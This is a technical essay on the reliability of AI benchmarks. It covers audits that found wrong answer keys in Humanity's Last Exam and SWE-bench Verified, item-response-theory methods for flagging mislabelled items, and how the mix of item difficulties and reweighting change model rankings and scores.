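The counting rule matters because experts make mistakes too. Suppose three experts independently check a sound question, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting its answer. At least one will reject it 27% of the time, and two or more only 3% of the time. Counting every dissent as an error therefore exaggerates the number of errors, while requiring a majority can miss an error that only one expert knows enough to spot. Both rules count only suspected errors, and to confirm one, someone has to work out the right answer and show that the key differs.

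Physicists did this for part of the exam while preparing a study of how well models check each other's reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) started with 228 questions in physics and related fields and kept the 99 that had no images, required an exact answer and needed several steps of physical reasoning. They found that the recorded answers to 16 of these were incorrect or physically impossible, and reported the errors to the organizers.

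They also dropped 11 of the 90 questions in their main study because the questions were flawed. Three described imaginary universes too loosely to have a single answer. Another, about metal fatigue, omitted the maximum number of load cycles. Its recorded answer assumed 10 million, although one million is just as standard. Of the remaining 79 questions, 14 needed a corrected answer. In total, 25 of the 90 (28%) had a wrong answer or a flawed question. The sample excludes multiple-choice and factual questions, so the rate for all the physics questions could differ.

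*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately, and several models tried each question eight times. The project's own experts used both sets of results to make the final decision, accepting a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that both the question and its answer were sound. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the project's own experts settled on a final version.

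The audit accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Questions in the last two groups, 73% of the exam, were not necessarily wrong. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which has no effect on scores. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a history question could be left as uncertain because nobody suitable was available to settle it.

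The scores give a better idea of how many questions had errors that mattered. The table shows accuracy in percent on the questions without images, averaged over five runs. "Changed" questions are those whose wording or answer the team revised:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
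| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the total. The gains of four other models give the same share, and those of the remaining two give 24% and 29%. These shares are close to what FutureHouse and the physicists found, although some of the changes fixed only notation or wording.

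The corrections raised every score but hardly changed the ranking, apart from breaking a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. They also narrowed some gaps. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

Every model scored higher on the corrected questions than on the revised exam as a whole. Some of these questions may never have been very hard, and may have passed the filter only because their answer keys were wrong. Models also helped propose the corrections, which may have pulled the new keys toward answers that models tend to produce. It isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each factor contributed.

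### Questions that all twelve models missed

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for suspicious items in benchmarks without a difficulty filter. They ran twelve models from six developers on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve solved 1,448 of the questions, and all twelve missed 107.

On 94 of those 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. If the models had picked at random among the wrong options, this would have happened on only about 20. So the models were not just guessing, but they could still have made the same mistake, since they learn from much of the same text.

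Many of the 107 questions fell into three groups. Some had garbled answer options, and others, read naturally, supported the models' answer rather than the key. The third group came from PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a claim. For these questions, the answer depended on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One PubMedQA item asks whether a disability scale is adequate by itself for measuring stroke outcomes. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

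Nananukul and Kejriwal say these questions warrant review but do not call them confirmed errors, because no clinician had independently judged them. They asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the keys. It judged the keys to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed (13%). A benchmark containing only the questions that all twelve models missed would therefore have mostly doubtful keys, at least by Claude's judgment.

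Removing all 125 doubtful questions left the ranking of the twelve models unchanged. Only 60 of the questions could have affected the ranking, because every model missed the other 65, which therefore lowered every score by the same amount. The four leading models' scores are too close for these benchmarks to rank them reliably, with or without the doubtful questions.

### Human review and SWE-bench Verified

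SWE-bench Verified used human review to remove faulty items before anyone ran the benchmark. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, each built from a real problem report and the change that fixed it. The answer key is the set of tests that decide whether an agent's fix works, and these tests can be wrong in ways that a multiple-choice key can't. For example, a test may reject a working fix for not producing a particular error message that the report never mentions.

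In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 experienced Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the report was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer. OpenAI dropped any task that even one developer rated 2 or 3 on either problem. This rule discards some good tasks but lets fewer bad ones through.

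The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. Some tasks had both faults and some had others, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% in all. From the remaining tasks, it included as many as possible that would take more than an hour, then chose the rest of the 500 at random. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, about twice its 16% on the original.

By February 2026, OpenAI had concluded that the benchmark no longer measured progress in leading models, and it stopped reporting scores on it. It had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. Some tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify, and others checked for features that it did not ask for.

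The first review had therefore missed many faulty tasks, even with three developers per task and a strict rule. Reviewers in 2024 had to imagine which correct solutions a test might reject, whereas the later audit could focus on tasks that a strong model kept failing. The rate of faulty tasks was so high because the 138 audited tasks were a hard subset. The 82 faulty ones are only 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

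OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on some of the tasks. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task description in some cases. This makes the faulty tests worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the unstated details and pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. Such items favor models that have memorized the fix and can rank a weaker model above a stronger one, whereas a plain wrong key would lower every score equally.

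### Finding wrong keys from response patterns

Having six reviewers for every item in every benchmark is impractical, so auditors need a way to choose which ones to check. Item response theory can help because an item with a wrong key produces an unusual pattern of results. Stronger models succeed more often on a sound item. If the key is wrong, weak models sometimes match it by guessing, but strong models agree on the right answer and the benchmark marks them wrong.

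Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with results from 114 models. Three of the benchmarks consist of factual multiple-choice questions. In the other four, a model has to pick the better of two or more responses to a request. The chance that a model of ability θ matches the key is

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

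Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates models. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, and an extremely strong one with probability *d*. On a sound four-option item, *c* might be 0.25 and *d* close to 1, so the curve rises with ability. If *d* were 0 instead, the curve would fall from 0.25 toward zero.

Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. This kept most of the suspicious items from distorting the scale. They then fitted each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the results:

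$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when a curve makes the observed results more probable. If the difference is positive, the falling curve fits better and the method flags the item.

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of the 19,164 it could analyse. To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each key. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as having wrong keys. Of all 874, it classified 81% as having either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. But there were about 18,300 unflagged items, so that 3% is roughly 550 faulty items. The method apparently found a little over half of all the faulty items.

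These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.4, which may share the other models' mistakes. Land and Bikel reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand and confirmed many errors, but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a key when neither answer was clearly better. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, although this doesn't rule out mistakes common to all of them.

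A simpler method did nearly as well. It ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models missed them, and 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong keys. The IRT method needs many models. Its accuracy among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models and 97% with half of them, but only 71% with seven.

Some of the errors are easy to see. In one GSM8K question, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The key is 150, while the correct answer, 240, is not among the options. Benchmark builders introduced other errors when they reused questions. A physics problem about a hawk dropping its prey had the correct key, 209.1 meters, until MMLU-Pro turned it into a ten-option question and recorded the key as 198.7. JudgeBench, a later benchmark, copied the wrong key.

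Attempts to make items harder also created errors. RM-Bench tests whether models prefer a correct response to a flawed one. To catch models that prefer style to substance, its hard version pairs a very short correct response with a long, well-formatted flawed one, but the short response is sometimes too short to be useful. In one item about how to make escargot, the response marked as better is a one-sentence summary, while the one marked as worse is a full recipe. The method flagged 32% of the hard chat items it analysed and 15% of the easy ones.

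Items that every model misses need separate treatment, because they have no pattern of right and wrong answers to fit. All the models except the specialized reward models, which are trained to score responses, disagreed with the key on 27 items. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste, so none was simply a hard item with a correct key. Most of the 27 came from RM-Bench, however, and unanimous failure might mean something different on expert science questions.

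A model that often matches wrong answer keys may have trained on them. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel say this warrants investigation but doesn't prove that the model trained on those keys, because its training data is not public.

### Why deleting flagged items is risky

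A sound item can produce the same pattern as an item with a wrong key. Suppose Ledger has a tax question with a tempting wrong option. The 40 weakest models guess, and ten of them get it right. The other 74 have learned just enough about tax that they all choose the tempting option. The falling curve fits these results better than the rising one, so the method flags the item. If the builders delete it, they lose an item that could distinguish a better model from the current ones.

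This may have happened with GPQA Diamond, where the method flagged six of 165 questions. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because specialists had verified the keys. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option. Some of the six keys could still be wrong, since the study did not have new experts check them and the models' results alone can't show whether they are.

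Deleting too many items can also change how models compare. Suppose 30 of Ledger's 1,000 items have wrong keys, and neither model A nor model B matches the key on any of them. A solves 920 of the 970 sound items and B solves 900. A's lead comes from 20 very hard items that almost no other model solves. An audit that flags items most models miss will flag those 20 along with the 30 faulty ones. If the builders delete only the faulty items, A scores 94.8% and B scores 92.8%. If they delete all 50, the models tie at 900 correct answers out of 950.

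Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review. Reviewers can correct a wrong key, drop a question that has no single answer, and keep a sound item even if few models solve it. But if they check only items that strong models miss, they will mostly find errors that lower those models' scores. Wrong keys that the models match, because they share a misconception or were trained on those keys, will stay in the benchmark. To find them, reviewers also need to check some of the items that models appear to get right.

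## What does a score mean once the mix of difficulties has been chosen?

Even if every answer key is right, the proportion of easy and hard items can decide which model comes first. Suppose Ledger's builders sort their items into easy and hard ones. Model A solves 95% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones, while model B solves 88% and 50%:

| Share of easy items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
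| 90% | 88.5% | 84.2% |
| About 74% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 69.0% |

With 1,000 items, A's lead in the first row and B's lead in the last row are both too large to attribute to chance, so adding more items in the same proportions would not resolve the disagreement.

If *e* is the share of easy items, A's lead in points is

$$7e - 20(1 - e)$$

so every ten-point cut in the share of easy items costs A 2.7 points relative to B. The order can change only because each model is better at one kind of item. If B did better on both, no mix could put A in front, although the mix would still change the size of B's lead.

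Real models change places in this way. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 30 models on 35,550 questions with a method that gives more credit for questions that capable models fail. The new ranking mostly agreed with the ranking by accuracy (Kendall correlation of 0.85, meaning about 7.5% of model pairs changed order). GPT-4o had higher accuracy than Gemini 1.5 Pro but ranked below it under the new method, because Gemini 1.5 Pro answered more of the medium and hard questions correctly.

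Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite even though its accuracy was lower, at 20.2% compared with 30.5%. It solved 5.5% of the hard questions, while DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, so some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, and giving hard questions more weight makes lucky guesses on them count for more.

### A benchmark as a distribution of difficulty

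Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, extend this reasoning from two groups of items to a continuous scale. Each item has a difficulty *z* between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest), and *s*(*z*) is a model's chance of solving an item of that difficulty. The benchmark score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i)$$

The mix of item difficulties determines how much each difficulty range counts toward the score. If 400 of 500 items have difficulties below 0.3, the score mostly measures success in that range.

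To judge whether this weighting is right, an evaluator needs a target, which is the mix of difficulties the score is supposed to represent. For Ledger, it might be the mix in a year's work at a small accounting firm. Sun and colleagues measure how far a benchmark is from its target with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far items would have to move along the difficulty scale, on average, to match the target.

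Suppose a benchmark has five items with difficulties 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and the target is an even spread, which would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The items are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 away from these targets, so the distance, which is the average of these gaps, is 0.2.

This distance limits how much the benchmark can distort a comparison between two models:

$$|D_{\text{benchmark}} - D_{\text{target}}| \le L \times W$$

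Here each *D* is the gap between the models' scores, *W* is the distance, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the gap changes along the difficulty scale. Suppose easy items are at 0 on the scale and hard items at 1, and model A's lead over model B falls steadily from 7 points on easy items to −20 on hard ones, so *L* is 27 points. Changing a test from 90% easy items to 50% moves 40% of the items the whole length of the scale, so *W* is 0.4. The limit on the change in A's lead is 27 × 0.4 = 10.8 points, which is exactly how much it changes, from 4.3 to −6.5.

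If one model leads on the target mix by more than *L* × *W*, the benchmark is guaranteed to rank the two correctly. If the lead is smaller, the benchmark might reverse their order. The formula is harder to use with real models, because evaluators have to estimate *L* from the models' results at each difficulty. If the gap between the models changes abruptly at some difficulty, *L* is so large that the limit is useless.

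### Progress that falls between items

The five-item benchmark has no items with difficulties between 0.4 and 1. If training taught a model to solve problems with difficulties from 0.5 to 0.9, its score might not change. This matters to developers who use a benchmark to decide which training runs to continue.

Sun and colleagues prove that the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring items limits what a benchmark can detect. If a model improves only over a range of difficulty no wider than this gap, the improvement can go unnoticed however many times the evaluator runs the items. A wider range must contain at least one item, so a statistical test can detect the improvement with enough runs.

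The first half of this result describes the worst case, in which the model improves only inside the gap. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) trained and tested models on ten levels of difficulty and found that training helped less as the test items became much easier or harder than the training items, which is some reason to take local progress seriously. But a benefit that shrinks gradually would probably still show up on the items at the edges of a gap.

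The second half is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the test in the proof is based on the item with the largest improvement instead of a comparison of average scores. If a model's chance of solving one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME (a mathematics competition) rises from 20% to 60%, its score on the whole set rises by only 1.3 points, which a developer watching the average could easily miss.

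### Twenty-five benchmarks

Sun and colleagues applied both measures to 25 benchmarks. For 21 of them, they ran 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, giving each model 4 to 32 attempts at every item. For the other four, which are agent benchmarks, they used existing results from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated difficulty with the one-parameter IRT model, adding a guessing term for multiple-choice questions, and rescaled the estimates so that each benchmark's easiest item was at 0 and its hardest at 1.

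Having no particular use in mind, they took an even spread as the target. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from it, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10 between neighbouring items. The table shows some of the results:

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
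| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.263 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.469 |

MATH-500 has few large gaps, but its items are concentrated in one part of the difficulty scale. The AIME items are spread more evenly, but five gaps take up about half of the scale.

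The AIME gaps come mostly from having so few items. If 30 difficulties fell at random between 0 and 1, the largest gap after rescaling would average about 0.14, so the gaps in the three AIME sets are typical for sets of that size. For HumanEval's 164 items, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.03, and the actual gap is almost five times as wide. Sun and colleagues point out that a gap can hide progress whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. More problems of almost any kind would help AIME, but HumanEval needs problems of particular difficulties.

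To produce such problems, the team built BenchFill. It works as follows:

1. Find the largest gap and aim for its midpoint.
2. Take four existing items with difficulties near that point and have a language model rewrite each into four new ones.
3. Use another model to check the new answers, and discard items with wrong ones.
4. Run the original 12 models on the remaining items to estimate their difficulty.
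5. Use the items closest to the target as examples for the next round, for up to eight rounds.
6. Have at least three human experts check the final item.

The team tried this on eight benchmarks, adding three items to each. On average, the combined width of the three largest gaps fell by 32.7%. Placing three items perfectly would have cut it by 35.1%, and rewriting randomly chosen items with the same budget cut it by 17.5%. The team also released larger versions of four mathematics benchmarks, including an AIME 2024 set with 50 problems instead of 30.

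These figures show that BenchFill can hit a chosen difficulty. Finding out whether the larger benchmarks track training better would require running both versions on a model as it trains.

### How neutral is an even spread?

Sun and colleagues chose an even spread because it protects against not knowing where two models differ. Suppose an evaluator knows that one model leads by an average of 5 points across the difficulty scale, but not where the lead lies. An even spread always gives a measured lead of 5 points, while any other target could give less if the lead is concentrated in a range with little weight. The team presents the even spread as a default for evaluators who have no information about their target, not as the best choice in general.

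However, evaluators usually know something about the work being tested. If most of a bookkeeper's work is routine, an even spread of difficulties gives too much weight to unusual cases. An even spread also depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. If difficulties run from 0 to 1, squaring them would keep the items in the same order, but half of an evenly spread benchmark would then fall below 0.25. Evaluators can't tell from the responses alone which scale to use for an even spread.

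Rescaling adds another problem because the easiest and hardest items set the ends of the scale. If the builders remove the hardest item in the five-item example because its answer key is wrong, the remaining items move to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The distance from an even spread falls from 0.2 to 0.125, although the four items themselves haven't changed. A difficulty of 0.5 also means different things on different benchmarks. An item in the middle of MATH-500's range could be easier than anything in AIME.

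The team tested whether a more even spread of difficulties was useful. They removed items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks to make its difficulties more even, ranked the 12 models on the remaining items, and compared that ranking with the one from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random gave 0.895. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The correlation did not improve for three of the eight. Changing the mix can therefore make a ranking agree better with related tests, but the experiment is weak evidence that an even spread is the right target.

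### More than one kind of difficulty

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the one-parameter IRT model, a language model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. No mix of difficulties can therefore reverse the order of two language models. Sun and colleagues used this IRT model to estimate difficulty, but if it were exactly right, the reversals they warn about could not happen.

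In the one-parameter model, the difference between two models' log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) is the same at every difficulty. But model A's log-odds are 0.95 higher than model B's on the easy items and 0.85 lower on the hard ones, so no single pair of ability estimates can describe both results.

Sun and colleagues' data contain many results that go against the predicted order. The weaker of two models did better in 26% of item-by-item comparisons on MedQA, a medical benchmark, but in only 4% on AIME 2024. Some of these reversals are noise, especially on MedQA, where each model had four attempts per item instead of 32. The IRT estimates can still be useful as an approximate order of difficulty.

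The team also tried models with two or three separate abilities, but most didn't produce stable estimates. With only 12 test-takers, this is weak evidence about whether one ability is enough. Luo and colleagues had results from 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, and could fit a map that places models closer to the items that suit them. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug was better at logical deduction about three objects. Replacing some adjective questions with equally difficult deduction questions could therefore reverse their ranking without changing the mix of difficulties.

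Some score differences have little to do with the skill being tested. Two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 right out of 250 questions about humorous edits to names. One version led by about 30 points when the correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 when it was C. Changing which letters were correct could have affected their ranking more than changing the difficulty of the questions.

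People's judgments of difficulty can produce yet another mix. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic language skills, models had a median accuracy of 58% on questions people had labelled easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Replacing medium questions with hard ones to make the test harder could therefore have raised the models' scores.

### Recovering the score on the original mix

If builders make a benchmark harder by changing only the mix of easy and hard items, evaluators can undo the effect on scores. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) divides the items into bins by difficulty and weights the model's accuracy on each bin by that bin's share of the original items. Evaluators can correct for a cap on subsets in the same way. On a test where half the items are easy, model A scores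 95% on the easy bin and 30% on the hard bin. If 90% of the original items were easy, its score on the original test would be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%.

This works only if the hard items in the new benchmark are like the hard items in the original. Ledger's builders could ensure this by drawing extra hard items at random from their own pool. If they instead wrote trick questions about obscure tax treaties, A's accuracy on those would not show how well it does on ordinary hard bookkeeping, even if the questions were equally hard on average.

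Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three collections of small images, using earlier models' average error on each image as its difficulty. They built harder datasets in which half the images were a random sample and half were the hardest of the remaining images, and trained two types of neural network on each. The stronger network got 69.05% right on the harder version of CIFAR10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object. They used its accuracy in five difficulty bins to estimate that it would get 76.42% right on the original mix, and it actually got 76.69%. With this way of choosing hard images, all six estimates were within 0.8 points of the actual accuracy.

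The method did worse with equal numbers of hard images from each category. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, it estimated 78.75% accuracy for the simpler network, which actually scored 74.97%. Some kinds of clothing account for more of the hard images than others. Forcing equal numbers changed which images were in the hard bins, so accuracy on those bins no longer applied to the original collection.

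Filters based on particular models can break the condition in a similar way. If builders keep only items that GPT-4o fails, the remaining items of medium difficulty are not a random sample of medium items. Humanity's Last Exam has no natural original mix to recover, because its contributors could revise questions until models failed.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the original Ledger has 900 easy and 100 hard items, and a harder version has 100 easy and 900 hard. If A's score on the original mix is estimated from the harder version, the margin of error would be 3.9 points, because the 100 easy items carry 90% of the weight. Running A on the original 1,000 items would give a margin of 1.6 points. If the builders removed every easy item, there would be no accuracy figure for easy items to reweight.

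### Hard items or typical ones?

Evaluators choosing between leading models have good reason to prefer hard items. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that the useful items are those near the limit of what the best models can do. This is an assumption in their economic model, not an experimental result, but it agrees with the formula for item information. As models improve, useful items must be harder, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of writing them to rise faster and faster because few experts can do it.

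Zhou and colleagues ranked 12 models using the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information from their set of 41,871. Among strong models, this ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.90 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.24 when the ranking used all the items or a random 1,000.

That difference is striking, but the correlations are consistent with a comparison of only seven models. Seven models form 21 pairs, and the selected items put 20 of them in the same order as the human votes, compared with 13 for the full set. When the comparison included weak models, the correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.69, or one more pair in the right order. Selecting informative items therefore seems to help mainly when the models are close in ability, but measuring how much it helps would require more models.

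Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often it will succeed. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A sample of last year's journeys in a country gives a sensible estimate of how well the car would do there. If people still make the same kinds of journey, a test filled with difficult ones would give the wrong estimate unless the evaluator corrects for it.

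Training a model to do well on a hard benchmark can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. In the same image experiments, the simpler network got 43.2% right on the original CIFAR10 mix when trained on that mix, but only 24.5% when trained on a set with extra hard images and none of the easiest ones. The stronger network lost less than two percentage points. These are small networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

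In an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the linguist Christopher Potts considers standard tests unrealistically generous, because nothing guarantees that real inputs will resemble a system's training data. He recommends tests designed to confuse systems, for instance by adding misleading sentences to a passage or using regional accents in speech.

Much of this disagreement is about what people will use the system for. A representative test of a phone service should include regional accents, because callers have them. Meaningless sentences inserted to confuse a model belong in a representative test only if real documents contain something similar. Potts has a good argument for including unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't follow that the hardest inputs a tester can invent should make up half the score.

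### What a low score on a hard set shows

A low score on a deliberately hard benchmark shows that the model fails most of its items under the test conditions. If the answer keys are right, the score also shows room for improvement, and differences between models' scores can show which model does better on such items.

A model's score on a hard set doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use. Suppose a model solves 10% of the hard set, but items like these make up only 1% of real work and it solves 99% of everything else. It would succeed on about 98% of real work. Another model with the same score could fail a quarter of the easier tasks and succeed on only about 74% of real work.

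In the August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI warns that error rates on its "Production Benchmarks" are "not representative of average production traffic". These benchmarks check whether a model produces content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI built them around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly. A model could fail 10% of these conversations while failing far fewer of those that users normally start. To estimate the normal failure rate, OpenAI would need a random sample of conversations or the share of traffic at each difficulty.

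A low score also doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A model that fails a problem on one attempt might solve it on the next, or with more time or a different prompt, as with the BIG-Bench Hard tasks that models solved once they wrote out their reasoning. A high score on hard items doesn't guarantee success on easy ones either, since the leading models still miss some simple questions in Humanity's First Exam.

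### Why scores move when builders refresh a benchmark

According to OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5, the company introduced the harder conversations because its recent models were close to perfect on the previous set, which was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results on the previous set. A model can score lower on the new set even if it is just as safe as before.

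A harder mix lowers some models' scores more than others'. If Ledger's builders go from 90% easy items to 50%, A's score falls by 26 points and B's by 15.2, although neither model has changed. Scores can also fall because the new items have not leaked into training data. They can rise because builders corrected wrong answer keys or removed very hard items. If builders selected the new items because a model had just failed them, that model will probably do better on them in its next run through luck alone.

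Evaluators can separate some of these causes by running the same models on both versions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this approach to link different groups of items. In each benchmark, between 3,467 and 4,680 models had answered every item, so any systematic difference in their results between two groups came from the items rather than from which models had taken them. The method adjusts each group's scale until the models' overall results match across groups.

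*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. For each one, it fits a curve that gives the expected score at every level of ability. The same ability might correspond to 90% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one, so the method can compare a model's results on both.

Linking works less well when models respond differently to the change. If an evaluator ran only A on both versions of Ledger, the refresh would appear to lower scores by 26 points. Adding 26 points to B's new score of 69% would give an estimate of 95% on the old version, but B actually scored 84.2%. Using more models would give a better estimate of the average change, but any single adjustment would still be wrong for A, B or both.
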